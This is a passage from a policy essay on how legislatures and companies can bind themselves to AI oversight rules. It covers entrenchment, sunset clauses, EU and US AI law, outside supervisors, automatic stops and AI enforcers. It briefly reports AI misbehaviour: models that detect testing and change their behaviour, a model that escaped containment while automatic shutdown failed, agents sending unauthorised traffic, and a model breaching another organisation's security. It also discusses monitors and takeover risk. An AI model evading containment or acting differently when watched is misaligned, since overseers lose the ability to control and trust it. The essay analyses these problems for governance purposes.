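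Posner and Vermeule want to abandon this doctrine. A government that can bind its successors can borrow more cheaply, because lenders worry less that a later majority will refuse to pay. By the same reasoning, a company would invest more in tools for human inspectors if it knew the duty to use them would last. Posner and Vermeule also point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date. Both kinds of clause limit a later legislature, since it cannot repeal an entrenched law and must re-enact an expiring one to keep it. They see no good reason to allow one and forbid the other.

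Two of their critics, John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky, rely on the constitutional clause that lets each house of Congress set its own procedures, which they think gives every Congress equal power over how it passes laws. Doran finds this circular. A later Congress has less power if an earlier one can bind it, the earlier one has less power if it cannot do so, and the clause does not settle which should give way. Julian Eule makes the more practical objection that entrenchment takes decisions away from the people who know most about what society currently needs. This is a serious objection to an AI rule written in 2026, since legislators in 2035 will know far more about how the systems behaved, but it is less serious if they can no longer evaluate that information.

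Sterk (2003) criticizes Posner and Vermeule's proposal for leaving open whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. Posner and Vermeule explicitly take no position on this, but they hold that a statute contradicting an entrenched law would be illegal whether or not a judge could strike it down. If no court would intervene, however, an agency whose rule had been illegally repealed would still have to stop applying it.

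Doran thinks both sides are arguing over something that hardly exists. Each house of Congress is the final judge of its own procedures, so a Congress that ignores an earlier ban on repeal makes its action valid by treating it as valid. Scholars on both sides have struggled to find federal examples of hard entrenchment. Doran suggests studying the obstacles that legislatures routinely create, such as committees and rules of debate. A drafter could use them deliberately, for instance by requiring a repeal bill to go through a committee that publishes a report on it. A later majority could abolish this step too, but it would have to do so in public.

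Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) take a middle position in *Symmetric Entrenchment*. They consider entrenchment by ordinary statute unconstitutional, partly because it would let a bare majority achieve what otherwise requires a constitutional amendment. As a matter of policy, they presume that entrenchment is desirable only if passing the rule took the same supermajority as repealing it. The supermajority requirement improves the quality of the rules that pass, which compensates for the difficulty of repealing them. The drawback for AI is delay, since legislators' ability to judge the subject may decline before a testing rule that needs a two-thirds vote can pass.

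### How fiscal rules and constitutions have lasted

Governments have tried for decades to limit their own future spending because they expect to be tempted to overspend. The US Budget Control Act of 2011 capped much of federal spending for ten years and enforced the caps with automatic cuts. Doran records that three successive Congresses relaxed the caps, first for 2014 and 2015, then for 2016 and 2017, and then for 2018 and 2019. A fourth law, passed in 2019, raised them for the last two years. The act had some effect, since the automatic cuts were made in 2013, but later Congresses changed its limits whenever they found them too tight.

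The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, an older American rule, has worked less well. It requires the government to cut certain spending automatically if new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. In 2017 Congress passed tax cuts with an estimated cost of about $1.5 trillion over ten years, and in 2021 it passed a relief package of about $1.9 trillion. It left the tax cuts out of the official tally and postponed the spending cuts that the relief package would have triggered. No automatic cut took effect in the act's first 15 years, although the requirement remained law.

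Germany's constitution has included a *debt brake* since 2009, which limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit after adjusting for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of national income. Public debt fell from about 80% of national income in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, though steady growth and low interest rates helped. Parliament then used the emergency exception every year from 2020 to 2023. But the Constitutional Court enforced the rule in November 2023, when it stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund.

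Germany loosened its debt brake quickly once the largest parties agreed. On 4 March 2025 party leaders announced a plan to exempt defence spending above 1% of national income and to borrow €500 billion for infrastructure outside the limit. By 21 March both chambers had approved the constitutional amendment with two-thirds majorities. The outgoing parliament voted on it because parties that might have blocked the plan had just won more than a third of the seats in the next one.

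A supermajority requirement protects a rule only as long as enough legislators oppose repealing it. If legislators in every party get their views on AI safety from similar AI systems, they may all support a mistaken repeal, and the requirement will not slow them down.

Whole constitutions often do not last long either. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the typical lifespan of constitutions written since 1789 at about 19 years. New constitutions often copy parts of old ones, so a particular provision may outlast the document it first appeared in. The book also reports that constitutions that are easier to amend tend to survive longer, perhaps because people can repair them instead of replacing them. Making an AI rule almost impossible to amend may therefore encourage later governments to get rid of the whole arrangement.

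The record of fiscal rules probably overstates what law could do for oversight. A budget deficit is a published number, so a court or a newspaper can see when a government exceeds the limit. The German judges could point to €60 billion in the wrong fund. No comparable figure shows whether a reviewer understood a safety file, so an oversight rule needs to include something that can be counted, such as the share of tests that staff repeated themselves.

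### Groups that gain from keeping the rule

Levinson argues that powerful people obey some rules they could abolish because some arrangements create their own supporters. The American tax deduction for mortgage interest, for example, has created a large body of homeowners and lenders who would fight its abolition. An emissions trading scheme may be politically safer than a carbon tax that economists prefer, because companies that own valuable permits will defend the scheme. Courts can be only part of the explanation, because a popular president would still need a reason to obey the judges. James Madison called rights that existed only on paper "parchment barriers" and expected them to fail whenever a majority felt strongly enough.

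People also make investments in one system that they cannot easily transfer to another. Political parties shape themselves around the electoral rules, and campaign groups hire lawyers because courts have power. Rivals may keep a rule because each expects the others to keep it too, or because agreeing on a new one would be difficult. Eventually people stop thinking of the rule as something they could change. All these effects grow over time, so a rule is most vulnerable in its first years.

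The testing rule's supporters might include independent laboratories, makers of inspection tools, trained reviewers and insurers. Large developers might join them once they had paid for compliance departments that smaller rivals could not afford. Opposition would grow as well, because every hospital or bank that comes to rely on AI gains from faster approvals. Levinson also notes that policies can weaken their own defenders. Deregulation of American airlines, for example, made the industry less united and so less able to win back its old protections.

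Some of these supporters would defend the rule without defending its purpose. A laboratory that charges for each certificate benefits from a law that requires certificates, whether or not its staff find any faults. It might oppose an expensive test of its own reviewers as strongly as it opposes repeal. A drafter would do better to give influence to people who lose money when a bad model passes review, such as insurers who must pay for the damage, because they have a reason to care whether the review works.

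Levinson also explains why an institution may last longer than a single policy. People judge an institution by the whole range of decisions it may make, including many they cannot predict. A company that dislikes one of a regulator's rules may still want the regulator to exist, because the regulator's approval reassures customers. *Superstatutes*, ordinary laws that are said to become entrenched, combine both kinds of support. According to *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), the theory behind the term traces these laws to successful social movements and to the agencies that carry out the laws.

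The U.S. Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within days of the 2023 executive order. The next administration revoked the order but kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changing its priorities. An institution can evidently outlast the policy it was meant to serve, but this helps the testing rule only if the law ties the agency to testing. Levinson concedes that social scientists have no general theory of which arrangements will last.

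### AI law in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed oversight rules. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires that these overseers have competence, training and authority. Nobody has yet had to comply with either duty. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, the Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July. The Council's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

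The process took about eight months, although it required the agreement of the Commission, the Parliament and a majority of national governments. Technical standards were supposed to show companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. This delay became one of the official reasons for postponing the duties. By October 2026 the bodies had published one of the standards. When a legislature makes a rule depend on documents that have yet to be written, it gives the people writing them some power over when the rule begins.

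The same amendment lets the Commission limit the act's application where laws on medical devices, toys or lifts contain similar AI requirements. It can do so through implementing acts, which do not need a new vote in Parliament. Machinery is exempt from direct application, though the Commission may add AI safety requirements to the separate machinery law. These changes may only remove duplication, and the amendment also tightened the act in places, for example by banning systems that generate nude images of real people. But a future Commission could narrow human oversight for one type of product at a time without repealing Article 14.

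Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the postponement, but she thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem. If she is right, companies will have the same complaints in late 2027 and a precedent for another delay. On Levinson's account, delay also does lasting damage, because groups with a stake in the rule form more slowly when nobody has to follow it yet.

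A rule can also lose its reach even if nobody amends it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU wrote the AI Act for systems with a clear purpose and fairly stable risks. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the act, but many may fall outside the high-risk category because an agent that can do almost any office task does not fit easily into a list of dangerous uses. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 would then not apply to them. Gardhouse et al. also doubt that governments can afford the expertise needed to supervise agents.

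California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company may amend the framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. The law therefore makes a company's commitments enforceable only until the company amends them. This still improves on a voluntary promise, because a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework to meet a deadline.

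*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The July attack on Hugging Face had involved such models and fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The proposed amendment would cover a narrow class of incidents, in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. If passed, the amendment would be as open to repeal as the original law.

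Congress has not passed a comparable statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main feature | Weak point as a lasting commitment |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
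| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Approval can become routine |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Most measures start after 18 months |

The weak points are inferences from the design, since none of the proposals has become law. Housing the regulator in the Commerce Department would also let a new administration change how it used its powers within weeks, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will. But if stronger state laws are left in place, a federal repeal would not remove every rule at once.

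The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have not yet agreed a text, so the compact has no notice period for withdrawal, and it may turn out to be a declaration that they can drop without notice. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended an AI bill that would require prior approval for high-risk systems, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. If the bill waits for the compact, Britain will have no such law for some of the years in which its legislators can still judge AI well.

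### Sunset clauses and their reverse

A legislature that worries about outdated rules can add a sunset clause, which ends a rule unless a later vote renews it. It can also do the opposite by banning an activity and voting to permit it only for limited periods, so that the ban returns if the legislature does nothing.

Suppose, for example, that a divided legislature has a one-in-three chance of passing any AI bill in a given term, independent of other terms. An oversight rule that needs renewal every term then has at most a (1/3)³, or about 4%, chance of surviving three terms, even if every bill that passes is a renewal. A rule that stays in force until repealed has at least a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance, even if every bill that passes is a repeal. If instead a ban on releasing new models stays in force until repealed and the permission to release them needs renewal every term, the permission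 has at most about a 4% chance of surviving three terms. Companies would probably lose that permission at some point, and the ban would remain.

The reverse of a sunset clause has a long history in military law. Since 1689 English law has forbidden the Crown to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament still renews the legislation behind the armed forces at least every five years, with shorter extensions in between. The requirement has lasted partly because everyone concerned has a reason to bring the matter back to Parliament on time. But the renewals have become routine, and few people now expect one to fail.

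An AI permission could be renewed just as routinely. If legislators renewed it 95% of the time, it would have about an 86% chance of surviving three terms, and the ban would hardly ever take effect. Reversing the default protects well against neglect and deadlock, but it does little against a legislature that confidently approves whatever an AI-written briefing recommends. The permission should therefore depend on the staff's test results as well as the legislature's vote. A minister could still ask Parliament to drop the test, but that would require a separate, visible change to the law.

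Madison disliked laws that expire together because he expected violent struggles over property each time they expired. Regular votes on permission for AI would also give lobbyists a fixed date to prepare for and make it hard for companies to plan.

A sunset clause suits subjects on which legislators expect their successors to know more and judge at least as well. If they expect their successors to judge worse, they should leave the restriction in place and make the permission expire. One law can do both. Technical details, such as the list of required tests, go out of date quickly and could expire every two or three years. The requirement that people without AI help check some of the evidence could remain until a legislature openly repeals it.

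### When review becomes a signature

All these devices protect the text of a rule, but the text can stay in force long after practice has changed, as could happen with Article 14. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the article sets a standard of capability, because the person must be able to override the system. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. But a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as whether a company appointed and trained someone, and this is weak evidence that she would catch a mistake.

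The same paper cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. These clinicians were doing work they had trained for and would presumably have counted as competent under Article 26. A hospital could show an inspector that their qualifications and training records were in order.

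*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes a British parliamentary committee's warning that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick also cites a 2022 review in which Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that many of these policies assumed abilities people do not reliably have, and that they could give false reassurance about flawed systems. An oversight rule that people cannot carry out may be worse than none, because officials will approve systems they would have rejected without the promise of a human check.

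Money and workload can turn human review into a formality without anyone deciding that they should. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the responsible person is or how to enforce the requirement. She mentions a report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade its models' answers had lost their work for using AI to do the grading. To an outsider, their grades would have looked like human judgements.

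Publishing more information helps only in some cases. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to voluntary commitments by leading developers. If a company keeps a simple statistical tool secret, a court can order it to disclose the method, which any trained person can then check. But some frontier models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even full access to the model may not reveal what it would do in use. Rost rated all six cases himself, and he acknowledges that the most capable systems in his sample also had the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show which of the two caused the problems.

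A statute can make hollow reviews easier to spot by requiring the regulator to publish results as well as follow procedures. The regulator could report what share of planted errors its reviewers found without AI help, how long they spent on each file and how often they rejected a model. Reviewers can manipulate the last two figures by leaving a file open while they do something else, or by rejecting a few harmless models to look independent. The share of planted errors found is harder to fake, provided that someone outside the agency chooses the errors and keeps them secret. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, the agency would still have its reviewers, forms and legal mandate, but a government would find it much harder to describe the reviewers' signatures as oversight.

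## Who enforces the commitment once the overseer is weak

If the reviewers' published score fell to 40%, somebody would have to stop approvals until they improved, perhaps over the objections of a minister, several companies and the reviewers themselves. The *enforcer* is the person, body or device that holds the committed party to the commitment when that party wants to be released. Ulysses relied on his crew, who had his earlier order to ignore his later ones, held the ropes and could not hear the song. An enforcer for the agency's testing rule would need three similar advantages:

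- The agency and its minister cannot dismiss the enforcer, cut its budget or choose what evidence it sees.
- The enforcer can block a release in time, without first persuading the agency.
- Whatever weakens the reviewers' judgement, such as lack of practice or reliance on AI summaries, does not weaken the enforcer's.

The clinicians who detained Helen met all three conditions because she did not employ them, the law let them act, and they were not manic. A court hearing a case about the testing rule would be independent and could issue an order, but it might fail the third condition if the judges and expert witnesses relied on the same AI summaries as the agency.

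An enforcer's independence can conflict with its expertise. Many of the people best able to interpret the evidence about a new model work for the company that built it, or used to. An agency that wants an enforcer with no ties to the industry may have to accept one who understands that evidence less well.

### Supervisors who can stop a release

Companies have begun to let outsiders check their work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that this falls short of control, because an outsider who can only warn, audit or publish does not change who makes the decision. Under their definition, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable for failing to act.

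Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model for its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues find three features of bank supervision missing from Anthropic's plan. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance. As a last resort, the supervisor can act directly, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no leading AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

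One proposal is to place a supervisor inside each company, paid from a pooled fund that an independent body administers. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. They could stop any action on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

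A supervisor may have such powers and still not use them. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers over the bank, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor of AI would face the same temptation to send one more warning, because a stop is public and expensive, and might prove unnecessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to show that someone has used or tested the stop under independent observation, or to admit that nobody has. They also want a record and review of the supervisor's decisions not to act.

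The supervisor that Rosenbacke and his co-authors propose would start with a contract, since a company can sign one without waiting for a law. They concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A company facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to a country the contract does not reach. To make leaving costly, they want investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers could act fastest, because a company cannot train a large model without computing power. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of that power and also own stakes in leading AI companies, so they are poorly placed to act independently. Rosenbacke and his co-authors think only a statute can bind companies that are unwilling to accept supervision.

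Rosenbacke and his co-authors also want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. If the head of the agency overrode a warning, the record would name her. She would then have something to lose, but the threat of blame, like other penalties, restrains an official who has doubts much better than one who sincerely trusts a mistaken summary. They acknowledge that people who face too much personal risk choose whatever is easiest to defend. In an agency that has relied on AI summaries for years, that will usually be the summary's recommendation.

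The supervisor's own judgement is the weakest part of the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect supervisors to depend on the company for access and for some of the expertise needed to interpret what they see. They suggest a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the supervisor's payroll and the company's, which would reduce this dependence but not remove it. Even skilled insiders can be slow to understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

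One of their measures depends less on the supervisor's judgement. A company would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step can begin. A supervisor who couldn't carry out a review could still see that it was unfinished. The comparison of times is only a warning sign, because the length of a review is not a reliable measure of its quality.

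Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they disclose this interest. They describe their fifty historical examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Their distinction between warning and stopping remains valid without the examples.

### Trustees, founders and boards

A company can also create an enforcer within its own structure. Fortune described one such arrangement in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their wealth, as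 they have pledged to do. They lose it once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to drop a costly safety measure, but it does not restrain the founders, who include the chief executive and are therefore among the people the commitment binds. The trustees are more independent, since a higher share price does not directly enrich them, but their power to elect directors works slowly. If they thought a release on Friday would break a commitment, they could pressure the board or replace directors afterwards, whereas Rosenbacke's supervisor could block the release. The trustees also cannot veto changes to the company's safety commitments, because Anthropic's policy only requires the board to consult the trust first.

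The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so its value as an enforcer depends on who controls the amendments. If the trustees learn about the models mainly from the company's risk reports, and AI systems come to write most of the analysis in those reports, the trustees' judgement will weaken along with the company staff's. They would need their own technical staff and a budget the company could not cut.

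OpenAI's board used a more direct power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company could not function without the staff who opposed them. A company in which AI systems did most of the work would be less vulnerable to a walkout. Its board could enforce an unpopular commitment more easily, but its staff would also lose their best means of resisting a board that wanted to break a commitment.

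### Automatic stops

Stock exchanges use automatic stops because prices can fall faster than people can think. After the crash of October 1987, American regulators and exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, which halt trading once prices have fallen by a set amount. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index drops 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. As Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, people wrote the rule in calm conditions so that nobody would have to decide whether to stop trading during a panic.

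A stock market circuit breaker can work without human judgement because it responds to a public number that nobody disputes. An AI regulator's nearest equivalents are the reviewers' test score and the number of tests they have repeated, but someone has to produce both figures honestly.

Some automatic stops respond to a person's absence. A train driver must keep pressure on a lever called a dead man's handle, and the train stops if the driver lets go. In 1975 a London Underground train ran into the end of a tunnel at Moorgate with the driver still holding the handle down. The device could not detect a driver who had stopped responding to what was ahead. Similarly, a rule that requires a reviewer's signature cannot detect a reviewer who signs without checking the work.

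AI companies are building faster stops for their own models. OpenAI's post *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system of the same name that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or, when the risk is high enough, pause the job directly. Control Room marks the job as stopped and refuses its next request to run the model. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

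If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests that Control Room covers until the service returns. This default matters because an automatic stop has failed at OpenAI. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that during an incident on 20 September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The model kept running until a person ended the job by hand about two and a half hours later.

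Control Room can therefore act on an order from a person or from another AI system. Either way, it restrains OpenAI's models but not OpenAI itself, which decides what the monitors look for, which jobs the system covers and when a stopped job may restart. Rosenbacke and his co-authors would call this technical control, which means that somebody could stop the AI. They distinguish it from institutional control, which means that people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A company could connect the two by giving an outside supervisor a key to a system like Control Room. The supervisor's order to stop a job would then take effect in seconds, and the company could not restart the job without the supervisor's consent.

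Automatic rules can also be badly designed. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that halted trading on two of its first four trading days. Many observers thought investors were rushing to sell before the next halt. Regulators could see the damage and had the authority to act, so they suspended the circuit breaker that week. A badly designed automatic rule for AI would go on doing harm if nobody could suspend it.

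### AI systems as enforcers

An AI system could hold people to a rule that they can no longer apply unaided. In the agency's case, a company might need a digital certificate from an AI enforcer before it could release a model. The enforcer would draw the random sample of tests, compare the staff's results with the company's and read all the millions of pages of evidence. If a minister asked for an exception in 2031, the enforcer would refuse, and persistent lobbying would not change its decision.

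Speed is one argument for such a system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while human decisions remained as slow as they are now. If history had run ten times faster, the paper notes, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum. Human enforcers who met monthly would be little use at that pace. The paper adds that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration starts. An agency that wanted a trustworthy enforcer would likewise have to choose one early.

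AI might also make a promise last when circumstances change. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Ordinary promises face two problems. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that officials and their aims change, so a sincere promise from one government reveals little about the next.

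Both problems apply to the testing rule. A fine that worries a company in 2026 may be trivial to it by 2031, and the agency's next head may be less cautious than the current one. Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that, like the ropes, make breaking the promise extremely difficult or impossible instead of penalizing it. The measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. They think that in the hardest case, where the United States is certain to gain such power alone, a credible promise would require both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

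In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or more. People can copy digital information and correct any errors in the copies, so the goals need not drift. Officials die, retire and change their minds, but an institution could keep running copies of the same AI system. If later systems disagreed about what a rule meant, the institution could restart an early copy and ask it. They assume that developers have learned how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given.

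If that assumption holds, an AI enforcer could satisfy all three conditions better than any human organisation. It would need no salary from the agency, could control the certificate, and would not lose its judgement from lack of practice. But the agency wants a commitment because it expects to lose the ability to check whether AI systems work as intended, so it would be relying on the assumption it could no longer test.

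### Who checks the enforcer

Using an AI to enforce oversight is circular if the enforcer's reliability depends on the kind of system that people are supposed to oversee. Using a different model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Rosenbacke and his co-authors compare the problem to an old legal rule that one witness is no witness, and add that "one model checking one model is one witness".

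Suppose that the agency's AI checker and the AI enforcer each miss 5% of serious faults when tested separately. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of serious faults, or one in 400. But if developers trained them on similar data, the enforcer might miss 60% of the faults that the checker missed. Both would then miss 3% of serious faults, twelve times as many. Their separate test scores would be the same in either case, so the agency could discover the difference only by testing both systems on the same faults.

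The agency could reduce the circularity by choosing its enforcer while its staff can still judge one. Staff might spend 2026 testing a model thoroughly and then freeze it so that nobody could retrain it. But in 2031 the frozen model would have to assess evidence from much more capable systems, some of which might be able to deceive it. If it blocked everything it could not understand, it would soon block almost every new model. If the agency replaced it, staff would have to judge the replacement after losing the skill to do so.

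Another danger is that a perfect enforcer would hold people to a bad rule as firmly as to a good one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument applies to a wide variety of goals, including terrible ones. Human enforcement leaves some room for correction, since police can stop applying an outdated law, juries can acquit, and inspectors can overlook a pointless form. This leniency also lets people evade good rules, but it limits the harm when a rule's drafters failed to foresee something. An AI enforcer would remove that room unless someone could overrule it, and whoever could overrule it could also release the agency from its commitment.

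Whoever controls the enforcer could misuse it, even if the rule is sound. A system that can force a government to follow the testing rule could also force it to follow any other rule the system's operator wrote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the people who control the most powerful AI among the risks that remain even if AI systems do what those people want. Splitting control among several bodies would reduce that risk, but they would have to agree before anyone could repair a faulty enforcer.

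### Prohibitions that need little judgement

A defender of automatic or AI enforcement can reply that these problems mostly affect rules that require case-by-case judgement. Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes great skill, and people with less skill cannot check the answer. But a small program could check whether staff repeated 5% of the tests, since that only requires counting, and even reviewers who had lost most of their other skills could confirm the count.

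| Rule | What the enforcer must establish | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must repeat a random 5% of the tests | How the sample was drawn and how many tests staff repeated | Little |
| No training run may exceed a set amount of computing power | How much computing the run used | Little, if the meters are reliable |
| No internet access for models in training | Whether a model made a connection | Some, because a model may find an unexpected route |
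| No release unless reviewers understand the evidence | What the reviewers understand | A great deal |
| No release of a dangerous model | How the model will behave in use | A great deal |

OpenAI already enforces one of the simpler rules automatically. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and work stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

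The reply greatly reduces the circularity for the first two rules in the table, but a rule that is easy to enforce can gradually stop serving its purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, by 2031 a limit set in 2026 would allow a model that would have needed 243 times the permitted computing power when the limit was set. Even with an accurate meter and an incorruptible enforcer, the rule would then permit most of what it was meant to prevent. Someone would have to lower the limit regularly, and deciding how far takes judgement. The rule could include a schedule of reductions, but whoever wrote it would be guessing at the rate of progress.

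A prohibition also leaves open what happens after a stop. American share trading resumes 15 minutes after a halt because a short pause is often enough for people to regain their composure. Reviewers who have lost their skill will not regain it that quickly, and waiting does not make a stopped training run safer. The agency could automate the halt and require an outside body, whose members had passed the test with planted errors, to approve the restart. If nobody could pass the test, the halt would continue, and pressure to abolish the enforcer would grow the longer it lasted.

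## Whether a person's earlier will may override a later one

Anyone who enforces a commitment may have to choose between conflicting orders from the same person. Helen wrote in a directive that she wanted doctors to detain her when she stopped sleeping, even if she objected. Three professionals are now in her flat, and she objects. They can use the directive to prove that she once wanted this, but they still need a reason to put that wish above her present one.

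A person's later wish usually overrides an earlier one. A person who makes a new will cancels the old one, and a patient who signed a consent form on Monday can refuse the operation on Tuesday. The later wish is normally based on more information, and it comes from the person who is about to live with the result. A defender of self-binding has to show that these reasons don't apply to Helen, or that something outweighs them.

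### Arguments for the earlier wish

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended *precedent autonomy*, the view that a person's earlier, competent wishes should govern after she has lost competence. Gergel and Owen cite his example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions while competent and later, in a deranged state, pleads for a transfusion. Dworkin thought doctors must respect the refusal.

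In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin applied the idea to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She skipped around at random in her mystery novels, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed one of the happiest people the student had ever met. Dworkin imagined that years earlier Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thought that if she then caught pneumonia, respecting her autonomy would mean letting her die.

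Dworkin argued that we should respect people's choices because doing so lets them shape their lives by their own values. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack that claim to respect and her last competent decision stands. If the reason were instead that people usually know what is good for them, the earlier Margo would have little authority, because she had never lived with dementia. Dworkin also distinguished the enjoyment of pleasant experiences from what he called *critical interests*, a person's interests in living the kind of life she thinks good. Years of contented dementia could be pleasant and still damage Margo's critical interests.

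Dworkin is right that a wish can keep its authority after the person can no longer hold it. Most people would think it wrong to ignore a woman's instructions about her children once she fell into a coma. But she wants nothing that conflicts with those instructions, whereas Margo enjoys her life and Helen wants to stay at home. To cover their cases, Dworkin must also claim that a present wish loses its authority when the person loses capacity. Precedent autonomy is therefore only as reliable as the assessment of capacity. It also gives little support to instructions unrelated to a person's deeper values, such as a preference for one sleeping pill over another.

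Of the 50 articles that Stephenson and colleagues reviewed, 18 mention the argument that a directive gives effect to the decisions of a person's authentic, well self. Only three mention the difficulty of telling which wishes are authentic.

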